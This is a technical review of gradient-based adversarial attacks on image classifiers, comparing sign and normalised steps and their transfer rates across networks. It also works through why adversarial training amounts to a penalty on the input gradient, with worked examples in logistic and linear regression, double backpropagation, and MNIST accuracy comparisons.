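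If the gradient never changed, the sign attack would still increase the loss more. Ten sign steps would end at a corner of the ball, where a linear loss is highest. Ten steps with the rescaled gradient would end at a long normalised step with its largest entries clipped. For the example gradient and an L∞ budget of 0.5, that is (0.50, 0.42, 0.14, −0.28), with a predicted increase in loss of 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the sign attack. Any advantage of the rescaled gradient must therefore come from curvature or from how well its perturbations transfer to other networks.

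Cheng and colleagues mainly tested the second possibility. They used 1,000 images from an attack competition at the 2017 NIPS conference and allowed ten steps and an L∞ budget of 16/255. They computed perturbations on each of four ordinary networks and counted how often these fooled the other three and a further three adversarially trained networks. White-box success was close to 100% for every version of the attack, so it can't be used to rank them.

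They also tried an adaptive scale. It sorts the derivatives by magnitude and picks a multiplier that moves the K-th smallest by exactly α, so that all steeper coordinates move further. For ordinary targets they set K to 120,000, which means that more than half of the coordinates move by more than α. Averaging their results over all pairs of source and target networks gives these transfer success rates, in percent:

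| Attack and target | Sign | Gradient at equal length | Gradient at adaptive scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum, ordinary targets | 27.7 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| Momentum, ordinary targets | 56.6 | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| No momentum, adversarially trained targets | 10.5 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Momentum, adversarially trained targets | 21.8 | 25.2 | 24.1 |

Without momentum, the gradient scaled to equal length transfers clearly better than the sign, even though its measured perturbations were about 10% shorter than those of the sign attack. The result for the adaptive scale is harder to interpret, because its perturbations were about 1.7 times as long. Cheng and colleagues also chose K by plotting success against the same networks they then used as targets, which somewhat favours the adaptive version.

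Momentum affects transfer more than the choice of step does. Adding it to the sign attack doubles transfer to ordinary networks, and replacing the sign with an equal-length gradient then lowers transfer by about a point. Cheng and colleagues attribute this drop to clipping, which distorts the direction that the gradient step is meant to preserve. With momentum, the running sum of gradients grows large, and by the tenth step clipping to the ball changes 15% of the coordinates, compared with 0.8% without momentum.

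The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 9.5 points for untargeted transfer, while the introduction reports 11.3 points for ordinary targets and 7.0 for adversarially trained ones. The 9.5 is the average of those two figures, weighted by the number of network pairs. The detailed results support the 11.3 but show a gain of about 10.6 rather than 7.0 for adversarially trained targets, so the abstract appears to understate the gain. More seriously, the 11.3 mixes the two versions of the method. Over the five attacks that Cheng and colleagues modified, the equal-length gradient gained about 7 points on ordinary targets and the adaptive scale about 15.

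For targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks, the abstract reports that the adaptive scale gives an average gain of 12.7 points and a maximum of 15.1 on the networks used to compute the perturbations. On a held-out network, the average gain is 8.3 points and the maximum is 18.5.

Transferring a targeted attack is much harder, because the second network has to make one particular mistake. The plain sign attack succeeded on at most 1.2% of images for any held-out ordinary network, compared with 0.8% to 4.6% for the equal-length gradient and 1.5% to 10.5% for the adaptive scale. An attack that also resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient did better throughout. With Inception v3 held out, it succeeded on 15.3% of images with the sign, 22.5% with the equal-length gradient and 36.9% with the adaptive scale. But for one adversarially trained target, a momentum attack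 succeeded on 4.4% of images with the sign and on slightly fewer with either the equal-length gradient or the adaptive scale.

### Tuning the scale of the gradient

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, also remove the sign function, but they multiply the gradient, or its running sum, by a fixed constant. They searched for the best constant on validation images, then attacked new ones with L∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

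The gains are smaller than those of Cheng and colleagues but come with shorter perturbations. In a momentum attack computed on one CIFAR-10 network, average success on seven other ordinary networks rose from 85.8% to 89.6%, while the root-mean-square change fell from 5.84 to 5.75 out of 255. In an ImageNet attack that blurs the gradient before each step, average success rose from 79.4% to 81.8%, and the root-mean-square change fell from 11.1 to 9.7. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, success rose by about 10 points.

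These attacks stay within the same L∞ budget, produce perturbations with a smaller L2 norm, and still transfer better, which is fairly good evidence that the relative sizes of the derivatives carry useful information about other networks. The main weakness is that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues list the settings of the sign attacks they compare with but report no search over step size, and a sign attack with a tuned step might close part of the gap.

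They next trained a small network to set the constant at each step from the image and its gradient, using one classifier to supply the gradient and another to measure the attack's effect. The constants averaged 8.4 in one experiment and 7.7 in another, close to the value of 8 found by hand, and the attack did about as well as with the fixed constant. When the same classifier was used for both, the network output constants as large as possible, which raised white-box success but sharply reduced transfer.

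This may partly explain why removing the sign helps transfer more than white-box success. A very large multiplier followed by clipping sets almost every coordinate to ±ε, as the sign step does. The perturbation then uses the full budget even where the derivative is close to zero, and the sign of such a small derivative may well differ between networks.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Earlier research had found that perturbations transfer better when their pixels interact less, meaning that changing two pixels together has little more effect than the sum of the effects of changing each separately. For a gradient multiplied by γ, they derive an expected interaction of Aγ² + 2Bγ³, where B is not negative. They treat taking the sign as equivalent to using a very large γ and conclude that it produces more interaction.

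The argument is weaker than the measurements it is meant to explain. It leaves out clipping, which keeps a large γ within the budget. The formula grows with γ only if A is positive, or at least not strongly negative, but the proof establishes only the sign of B. The argument also replaces the sign with a larger multiple of the same gradient, so it compares step lengths, not directions. The histograms of measured interaction for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images do show lower values without the sign, so the conclusion may still be right.

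### Clipping and the raw gradient

Yang and colleagues looked at white-box attacks, where nearly all earlier L∞ methods had kept the sign. Their main experiment attacks an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They compare three updates. The first is ordinary PGD with the sign. The second replaces the sign with the raw gradient times a constant:

δ ← clip(δ) + α g.

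The third, which they call raw gradient descent, keeps a running sum u that never goes through clipping:

u ← u + α g, with g computed at x + clip(u).

The network only ever receives an image within the budget, but the attack's memory of past gradients can go beyond it. Robust accuracy was as follows, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Update | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Coordinates at ±ε after 7 steps |
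|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, clipped | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient, unclipped sum | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Clipping after each update hurts the raw-gradient attack because it erases how strongly the attack pushed a coordinate. If the limit is 1 and the first update pushes a steep coordinate to 3, clipping resets it to 1. An update of −0.5 then moves it to 0.5, even though the two updates together still strongly favour a high value. Without clipping between updates, the sum falls only from 3 to 2.5, so the coordinate stays at its limit of 1. A flat coordinate that receives two pushes of 0.2 ends at 0.4 either way. Clipping therefore removes information from the coordinates that most affect the loss. The sign attack loses less information because it has already discarded the magnitudes.

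Yang and colleagues add a second reason, proving that for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, the gain from a step has an upper bound that grows with the change in the perturbation. The sign makes larger changes than the clipped raw gradient in the early steps, and the raw gradient leaves many coordinates close to zero. But an upper bound does not show that a larger change produces a larger gain. The unclipped sum made smaller changes than the sign at every step and still did better in the end.

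The unclipped version also keeps more of the sign function than its description suggests, because clipping a large number to the range from −ε to ε gives ε times its sign. At the end of the attack, about 71% of the coordinates are at the limit, so their perturbation is ε times the sign of the accumulated gradient. Only the remaining 29%, where the accumulated gradient is smaller, keep their relative magnitudes.

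None of the three updates is the normalised step, because Yang and colleagues never divide the gradient by its length. They had to try multipliers from 1 up to 30,000 or more because raw input gradients are so small. The same multiplier applies to every image, including those on which the network is very confident and the gradient is even shorter. The results after one step also do not compare FGM with FGSM, because the sign attack started from a random point, the other two started from the clean image, and the step sizes were chosen by grid search for the iterated attacks.

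The lack of normalisation matters most on ordinary networks. In a transfer experiment on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50. The clipped raw gradient fooled that network on only 79.0% of images, compared with 98.8% for the sign and 98.2% for the unclipped sum. On a second ordinary network, DenseNet-121, the success rates were 43.1%, 65.7% and 79.7%, respectively. Cheng and colleagues had also clipped an unsigned gradient after every step, but they rescaled it separately for each image and got better transfer than with the sign. The most likely explanation is that using a single multiplier for all images leaves some almost unchanged. A large shared multiplier does less harm with the unclipped sum because the sum retains past gradients.

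Across 19 combinations of network, dataset and budget, a seven-step attack using the unclipped sum always matched or beat one using the sign, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points of robust accuracy. The clipped raw gradient beat the sign in four cases, one of them within the random variation between runs. All three updates performed about equally at a budget of 4/255, and at 16/255 the gap between the sign and the unclipped sum narrowed as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20. When Yang and colleagues also replaced the first two of 100 steps in one of AutoAttack's PGD variants, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points. The choice between these updates therefore makes little difference in a white-box evaluation with many steps.

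### Work from 2026

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) reports that a momentum attack using the sign won both the targeted and the untargeted contest in the competition that supplied Cheng and colleagues' images. The paper also explains why such attacks can nevertheless be unstable. Moving a coordinate by ε/T in each of T steps is the same as following its derivative gᵢ with a step size of ε/(T|gᵢ|). As the coordinate approaches its best value, the derivative shrinks and this step size grows, whereas classical convergence proofs require a step size that decays.

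A coordinate whose best value is inside its allowed range therefore keeps jumping back and forth over it. The paper's remedy is to shrink the steps as the attack proceeds while still using the sign of the gradient. A normalised step of fixed length has a similar defect, but only for the vector as a whole, because a coordinate with a small gradient moves little while others have large ones. So some of the benefit that Cheng and colleagues and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found may come from settling near a good point, and a sign attack with decaying steps might get that benefit too.

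Other attacks use a step between these two. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, includes a rule that keeps the sign of each coordinate but compresses the magnitudes. The rule takes the logarithm of each |gᵢ|, rescales the logarithms, and passes them through a function σ that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each result by the sign of gᵢ and a constant c. If the rescaled logarithms have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and σ is the usual logistic function, the example gradient gives c × (0.80, 0.58, 0.20, −0.42). The steepest coordinate moves four times as far as the flattest, compared with six times as far under the normalised step and the same distance under the sign step.

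How robust a defence appears can also depend on which step the attack uses. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with classifiers trained by standard supervised learning. Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning classifiers were much more robust to L2 PGD, which uses the full gradient. Under L∞ PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs, their advantage never exceeded 4 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the gradient an unreliable guide, and that an attack which discards magnitudes is less affected.

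That explanation is plausible, but L2 PGD and L∞ PGD differ in the shape of the ball as well as in the step, so the result can't show that the sign alone made the difference. Running sign steps inside the L2 ball, with the same L2 length as the normalised steps, would separate the two effects. Either way, a network may resist normalised steps only because its gradient is awkward for that attack, and a tester who uses no other attack would then overrate the network's robustness.

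## Why training on these perturbations penalises the input gradient

### The loss at a perturbed input

When the network is finished, ε‖g‖₂ and ε‖g‖₁ only predict how far each step will raise the loss. During adversarial training the weights can still change, so training can reduce the predicted rise itself. Substituting each step into the linear approximation gives

normalised step: J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₂

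sign step: J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁

To first order, training on perturbed inputs is therefore ordinary training with an extra penalty term that grows with the length of the input gradient. A long input gradient means that the loss changes quickly as the input changes.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) write the predicted increase for any norm as ε‖g‖\*. The dual norm ‖g‖\* is the largest value of g·δ for δ in the unit ball of the norm used to measure the attack.

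Their statement about training has a weight of ε/2 instead of ε, because it describes training on clean and perturbed inputs in equal parts:

½ [J(x) + J(x + δ)] ≈ ½ [J(x) + J(x) + ε‖g‖\*] = J(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖\*.

If the clean loss has weight α and the perturbed loss has weight 1 − α, the penalty has weight (1 − α)ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout, which halves the penalty's weight compared with training only on perturbed inputs with the same norm and ε.

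The argument also holds outside pixel space. *UniGame* (2025) applies it to normalised steps in a multimodal model's internal representation and arrives at the same penalty on the gradient with respect to that representation.

The two norms penalise gradients differently. Since ‖g‖₁ = √d ‖g‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two steps, the sign-step penalty falls when g becomes shorter or concentrates in fewer coordinates. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) uses this effect to get sparser maps of which pixels influence a classifier. Lyu and colleagues regard it as a drawback because the L1 norm, unlike the L2 norm, depends on the choice of axes and so treats some directions differently from others.

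At the start of training, the sign-step penalty also depends on the size of the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, with standard random starting weights, ‖g‖₂ is about the same for any input dimension d, while ‖g‖₁ grows in proportion to √d. A fixed L∞ budget therefore gives a larger initial penalty on larger images, while a fixed L2 budget gives about the same penalty at any size.

Input gradients are much smaller in adversarially trained networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba measured them in published ImageNet classifiers in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024). The average L1 norm was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For a Swin-B transformer, the corresponding averages were 3,892 and 37.

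### Holding the perturbation fixed

To first order, adversarial training loses nothing by its shortcut of treating δ as a constant in the weight update. Suppose that a small change in the weights changes g by dg and δ by dδ. The penalty is δ·g, and it changes by

δ·dg + g·dδ.

The normalised step δ always has length ε, so dδ is perpendicular to δ. Because g is parallel to δ, g·dδ is zero. For the sign step, dδ itself is zero unless a derivative changes sign. The change in g·δ is therefore δ·dg, the same as if δ were held fixed.

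The shortcut also avoids second derivatives. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights is Mδ, where M contains the mixed derivatives of J, once by each weight and once by each input coordinate. Computing this product directly means running backpropagation through an earlier backward pass. Adversarial training instead computes an ordinary weight gradient at the shifted input:

∇θ J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ ∇θ J(θ, x, y) + Mδ.

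The shift in the input brings in the term Mδ without any separate calculation.

The argument fails if the perturbation is a fixed multiple of the raw gradient, δ = cg. The first-order loss is then J + c‖g‖₂², and g·dδ is no longer zero because the length of δ changes with the weights. Holding δ fixed therefore gives only half the gradient of the penalty c‖g‖₂². The gradient of this penalty with respect to g also shrinks as g shrinks, whereas the gradient of ε‖g‖₂ has length ε for any nonzero g.

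*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) uses Danskin's theorem to show that, for linear models under an L2 budget, the gradient computed with the perturbation held fixed is exact for any ε. The exceptions are when the weights are all zero, so the perturbation has no direction, and when two different perturbations tie as the worst for an input.

The equality holds for the gradient of the loss in the weights, but not always for its curvature. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, measure that curvature with the perturbed inputs held fixed, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. With the normalised step, this would omit a term that arises because δ changes direction as the weights change, and that term can only add curvature.

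### Logistic regression, exactly

Logistic regression separates two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with a linear score w·x + b. Its margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classification is correct. The loss is ζ(−m), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is the softplus function, which is close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The input gradient is

g = −y(1 − p)w,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the true class. The normalised step is therefore −εy w/‖w‖₂, and the sign step is −εy sign(w). They reduce the margin by ε‖w‖₂ and ε‖w‖₁, and no other perturbation within the same budget reduces it more. The loss depends on x only through the margin, so both steps are exact solutions of the inner maximisation, however large ε is. The losses become

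normalised step: ζ(ε‖w‖₂ − y(w·x + b))

sign step: ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Goodfellow and colleagues print the second formula as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), where y also multiplies the norm. When y = −1, this gives the norm a minus sign, which would mean that the attack makes classification easier. Feng and Paudice give the correct form for the L∞ budget, and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves it for any norm.

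In both formulas the norm of the weights is inside ζ. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, adds a multiple of a norm of w (or of its square) outside the loss function. The table compares the two when ε‖w‖ = 1 and the coefficient of the weight decay is also ε:

| Margin m | Loss on the clean input | Increase from the perturbation | First-order penalty | Increase from weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
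| −2 (wrong) | 2.127 | 0.922 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.693 | 0.620 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.127 | 0.186 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 5 (confidently correct) | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 1 |

The first-order penalty is ε‖w‖(1 − p), so it shrinks as the probability of the wrong class falls, as does the exact increase in loss. Weight decay is the same for every example and keeps shrinking the weights even after the model classifies all the data with a wide margin. The slope of ζ is at most 1, so an attack can increase the loss by at most ε‖w‖, and weight decay with coefficient ε overestimates this increase.

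Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the overestimate is larger with several classes, because weight decay treats each class's score as though the attacker could perturb it independently. The overestimate is larger still in a deep network. They successfully trained maxout networks on MNIST with sign steps of ε = 0.25. When they instead applied L1 weight decay to the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that ε, left training error stuck above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but gave no regularisation benefit.

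The exact penalty remains for some correctly classified examples. For the normalised step, the perturbed loss is small only if m is well above ε‖w‖₂, so the input's distance from the decision boundary, m/‖w‖₂, must be greater than ε. If many examples are closer than that, no choice of weights removes the penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore warn that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already fits its training data poorly.

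### What the two penalties do to the weights

Suppose that the classes overlap enough for the perturbed loss to have a minimum at some finite, non-zero w. Let q be the average of yx over the training examples, with each example weighted by the probability of the wrong class at its perturbed input. Each entry of q measures how well one input coordinate agrees with the label on the examples that are hardest to classify. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for the normalised step,

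q = ε w/‖w‖₂.

The weights are proportional to the entries of q, so a coordinate with weak evidence gets a small weight, but rarely exactly zero. For the sign step, every coordinate with a non-zero weight has qⱼ = ε sign(wⱼ), and any coordinate with |qⱼ| < ε gets zero weight. An attacker who can move each coordinate by ε could more than cancel the average evidence in such a coordinate, so the model does better without it.

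If a linear classifier can separate the classes even after every allowed perturbation, the loss has no finite minimum. The weights w keep growing and the loss tends to zero, but the penalty can still affect the direction of w. Feng and Paudice prove that, for gradient descent with any constant step size and an L∞ budget, this direction converges to the unit vector u with the largest robust margin, which is the smallest value of y u·x − ε‖u‖₁ over the training data. The error after t steps shrinks like (ln ln t)/ln t, which is extremely slow.

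One of their examples has two inputs, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both with label +1, no intercept and ε = ¼. Ordinary training converges to the weight direction (0.89, 0.45). Training with the sign step converges to (1, 0), so the second weight becomes negligible relative to the first. This happens because the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first input from ¼ to 0, which removes that coordinate's evidence for the label.

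The normalised step would not change the direction, because the L2 penalty subtracts the same ε from every margin for any unit vector w. The unit vector with the largest minimum margin is still (0.89, 0.45). In separable linear problems, training on normalised steps therefore gives the same classifier as ordinary training, as long as ε is small enough to keep the perturbed classes apart.

### Linear regression

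Linear regression predicts a number y by w·x and squares the residual r = y − w·x. An attacker can change the prediction by at most ε‖w‖\* and will push it away from y. Ribeiro and colleagues thus get an exact loss,

(|r| + ε‖w‖\*)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*².

Lyu and colleagues described an exact solution as hard to obtain even for linear regression, but they considered a model that predicts several numbers at once, which makes the maximisation harder. With a single output, the maximisation reduces to this formula.

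The middle term is the gradient penalty, since the input gradient of r² has norm 2|r|‖w‖\*. It is zero when the prediction is perfect. The last term does not depend on the residual and acts as weight decay. With an L2 budget, it is the ridge regression penalty, a multiple of ‖w‖₂². With an L∞ budget, the dual norm is L1, which the lasso uses to set some weights to zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. Varying ε in L∞ adversarial training gave almost the same weights as varying the lasso's coefficient, and L2 adversarial training closely resembled ridge regression. Unlike ridge regression, L2 adversarial training sets all the weights to exactly zero once ε is large enough. They prove these matches only under conditions on the data and the size of the weights, although an approximate version holds for inputs distributed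 symmetrically around zero.

Adversarial training no longer matches ridge regression or the lasso when the model has more weights than training examples and can fit them all exactly. Of the many exact fits, adversarial training gives the one with the smallest dual norm when ε is below a threshold. Ridge regression and the lasso approach such a solution only as their regularisation coefficients tend to zero. For a single example with y = 1, ‖x‖₂ = 1 and weights w = ax, the adversarial loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². For ε < 1, its minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit. For ε > 1, the minimum jumps to a = 0. Ridge regression with coefficient λ gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows, so the fit is never perfect for λ > 0.

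To guarantee a small prediction error, the lasso needs a penalty coefficient proportional to the noise level in the data, which is usually unknown in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for L∞ adversarial training with an ε that doesn't depend on the noise level. The middle term contains |r|, so the penalty automatically becomes stronger when the data are noisier.

Sabelli finds the same adaptation over the course of L2 training. On high-dimensional, normally distributed data, the loss follows, up to constant factors, that of ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an L2 penalty that both change during training. The penalty changes because the exact loss pulls the weights towards zero with the strength of a ridge penalty whose coefficient is ε² + ε E|r|/‖w‖₂, where E|r| is the average size of the residual. This pull weakens as the residuals shrink. If training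 converges, the final weights are those of a ridge regression with the final value of the penalty.

### The second-order term and random noise

For a neural network the exact penalty has no such formula, but adding the curvature term improves on the first-order one. With the normalised step, the loss is

J(x + δ) ≈ J + ε‖g‖₂ + (ε²/2) gᵀHg/‖g‖₂².

Lyu and colleagues simplify the last term and relate it to Gaussian noise in four steps:

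1. They cut off the Taylor series after the second order, which gives the formula above.
2. They replace the Hessian H by the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the predicted probabilities but treats the probabilities themselves as linear in x.
3. For cross-entropy with a single correct class, this matrix equals ggᵀ exactly. The last term becomes (ε²/2)‖g‖₂², which is also half of ε² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Gauss-Newton matrix.
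4. They replace the Gauss-Newton matrix by the Hessian again and get (ε²/2) Tr(H).

Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation ε in each coordinate adds the same amount to the average loss, because the linear term averages to zero and the second-order term averages to (ε²/2) Tr(H). Training on normalised steps would then approximately combine a penalty on ‖g‖₂ with training on random noise.

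The second and fourth steps are weak. Since J = −log p(y), the exact Hessian is ggᵀ − ∇²p(y)/p(y), where ∇²p(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of p(y). The Gauss-Newton replacement drops the second term. In logistic regression, the Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, while ggᵀ is (1 − p)²wwᵀ, so the true curvature is p/(1 − p) times the approximation. They agree at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the true curvature is 99 times as large. In the table's example with margin 2, the exact increase in loss is 0.186. The true second-order formula gives 0.172, and the simplified one gives 0.126, hardly better than the first-order 0.119. For the misclassified example with margin −2, the simplified formula gives 1.27, while the exact increase is 0.92.

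The perturbations being compared also have very different lengths. Noise with standard deviation ε per coordinate has a typical length of ε√d, or about 55ε on CIFAR-10. If the noise had length ε, like the normalised step, its second-order term would be smaller by a factor of d. The link to Gaussian noise is best read as a loose analogy between two second-order terms.

At small budgets the first-order term matters more, and random noise has no such term. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training maxout networks on MNIST with random noise. Sign steps of size 0.25 still caused error rates of 86.2% after training with noise of exactly ±0.25 per pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between those values. The error rate was 89.4% after training without noise and 17.9% after training on sign steps.

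### Penalising the gradient directly

One can add the norm of g to the loss and differentiate the sum instead of perturbing inputs. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed this in 1991 as double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that it matches training on L2 attacks to first order.

They checked the match by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with L1 and L2 gradient penalties, with single-step L∞ and L2 attacks, and with seven-step PGD. For each method they varied ε and plotted the average gradient norm, the clean accuracy and the vulnerability to PGD. The curves for each penalty nearly matched those for the corresponding attack. After they converted the L∞ budgets to L2 by multiplying by √d, the curves for the two norms also nearly matched. The ratio of ‖g‖₁ to ‖g‖₂ was almost the same in all the networks, so training on the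 sign step did not noticeably concentrate the gradient in fewer coordinates. This is good evidence for the first-order account, but only for weak attacks, because the test attack changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a direct L1 penalty on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, and compared it with adversarial training on three-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

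| L∞ budget of the attack | Gradient penalty | PGD training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% | 0.4 points |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% | 1.2 points |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% | 4.5 points |

The difference grows with the budget, as it would if curvature were responsible. The match at small budgets may be close partly because the PGD model was trained for 4/255 throughout. The penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss was 1.5ε, three times what an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs would give.

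By their count, a batch takes two passes through the network in ordinary training, five with the gradient penalty and eight with three-step PGD. The measured times were 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds. By the same count, single-step adversarial training takes four passes, so the gradient penalty takes less computation than PGD but more than the fast gradient method.

The effectiveness of a direct penalty also depends more on the type of network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Its robust accuracy was only 6.8% with the gradient penalty, compared with 31.6% after PGD training. When they replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no kink, the figures were 30.0% and 32.6%. They attribute this to the gradient of a ReLU network not being differentiable, so that following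 the derivative of a penalty on it need not reduce the penalty. Training on perturbed inputs needs only first derivatives of the loss, and the loss at x + δ includes the effect of any kink between x and x + δ. The penalty did work on the ReLU networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, so kinks may make it ineffective only when it has to be strong.

### Where the equivalence fails

Gong and colleagues bound the error of the linear approximation by λε²/2, where λ is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes with distance. Relative to the penalty ε‖g‖₂, the error can be as large as λε/(2‖g‖₂), which grows as ε rises or ‖g‖₂ falls. Successful training shortens the gradient, so the relative error can grow unless λ falls as well. Catastrophic overfitting involves an extreme failure of local linearity.

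The first-order penalty also underestimates the perturbed loss when the model is confident. In logistic regression, an input with margin 5 and ε‖w‖₂ = 5 is exactly ε from the decision boundary. Its perturbed loss is ζ(0) = 0.69, but its clean loss plus the first-order penalty is only 0.04. Doubling w and b leaves the boundary and the perturbed loss unchanged but reduces the penalised loss by a factor of 80, to 0.0005. Training with a direct gradient penalty therefore encourages larger scores even when they give no protection, whereas training on perturbed inputs doesn't.

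A similar problem affects deep networks, because the backward pass multiplies the gradients of the scores by the prediction errors. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L₁-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, note that double backpropagation with a squared-error loss has little effect on examples that the network classifies well. They penalised the gradient of every output instead of the gradient of the loss, so that small errors would not shrink the penalty.

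They tested this on three small MNIST networks against sign steps of 0.3. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 50 roughly doubled robust accuracy, from 23% to 45% in the best network and from 3% to 6% in the worst. When they trained the same networks on these sign steps instead, accuracy under that attack was at least 95%. Robustness to the attack used in training can overstate robustness in general, but the gap is too wide for the penalty and adversarial training to be equivalent at this perturbation size. The penalty flattens the outputs at the training inputs, and a perturbation of 0.3 goes far beyond those points.

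Even at small perturbation budgets, penalising the gradient at training inputs does not necessarily reduce it at new ones. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the average gradient norm fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images.

A newer method has a similar limit. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the inner maximisation with a penalty on a set of sensitive input directions. It recomputes these directions at each training step without differentiating with respect to the input. The resulting models match three-step adversarial training up to ε = 0.02 and forty-step training up to ε = 0.012. At larger budgets, multi-step training does substantially better.

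### The normalised step applied to the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes the same normalised step in the space of the weights. It moves the weights a distance ρ along ∇θJ/‖∇θJ‖₂, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. By the same first-order argument, this penalises ρ‖∇θJ‖₂, which favours weights around which the loss is flat. It also computes two gradients per update, but its purpose is higher accuracy on new data. The weight gradient and the input gradient are related because the backward passes to the first layer's weights and to the input differ only in their last multiplication. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) restates a lemma that bounds the norm of the input gradient by a multiple of the norm of the weight gradient. The multiple depends on the training batch and grows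 with the first layer's weights, so a small weight gradient guarantees a small input gradient only if the multiple stays moderate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes the two as correlated in experiments, but calls it theoretically unclear how regularising one carries over to the other.

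## Effect on test accuracy in image classification

The penalty on the input gradient discourages large changes in a network's output when its training images change slightly. If this sensitivity comes from overfitting, the penalty should also reduce errors on unmodified test images.

### Early results with each step

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a maxout network that had an error rate of 0.94% on the MNIST test set. The network already used dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. Training on an equal mix of clean images and sign-step images with ε = 0.25 lowered the error to 0.84%.

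They then enlarged each layer from 240 to 1,600 units. The error on clean validation images had become too flat to determine when to end training, so they used the error on perturbed validation images instead. Five runs with different random seeds had an average test error of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%.

Lyu and colleagues trained the original maxout network on examples perturbed by normalised gradient steps, and also tried two convolutional maxout networks. The table gives the test errors and the budget of each step, measured in that step's own norm.

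| Network and dataset | No perturbations | Sign step | Normalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.94% | 0.84% (ε = 0.25) | 0.78% (ε = 1) |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.45% | 0.41% (ε = 0.1) | 0.39% (ε = 1) |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 12.93% | not tested | 12.28% (ε ≈ 2) |

Lyu and colleagues concluded that the normalised step consistently does better. They saw this conclusion as stronger because they had not tuned the step's budget, ε, for maxout networks. They had chosen ε = 1 from four values on a network with sigmoid units. For CIFAR-10 they multiplied this value by √(3072/784) because the images have more coordinates.

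### How much the difference means

The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, so error rates of 0.84% and 0.78% mean 84 and 78 errors. If the two networks made their errors independently, the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of about 13. They probably misread many of the same digits, which makes the comparison more precise, but a gap of six is still significant at the 5% level only if the second network made no error that the first avoided. Four of the five runs by Goodfellow and colleagues produced 77 errors and the other produced 83, so a change of random seed alone can account for a gap of six, and the convolutional networks differ by only two errors.

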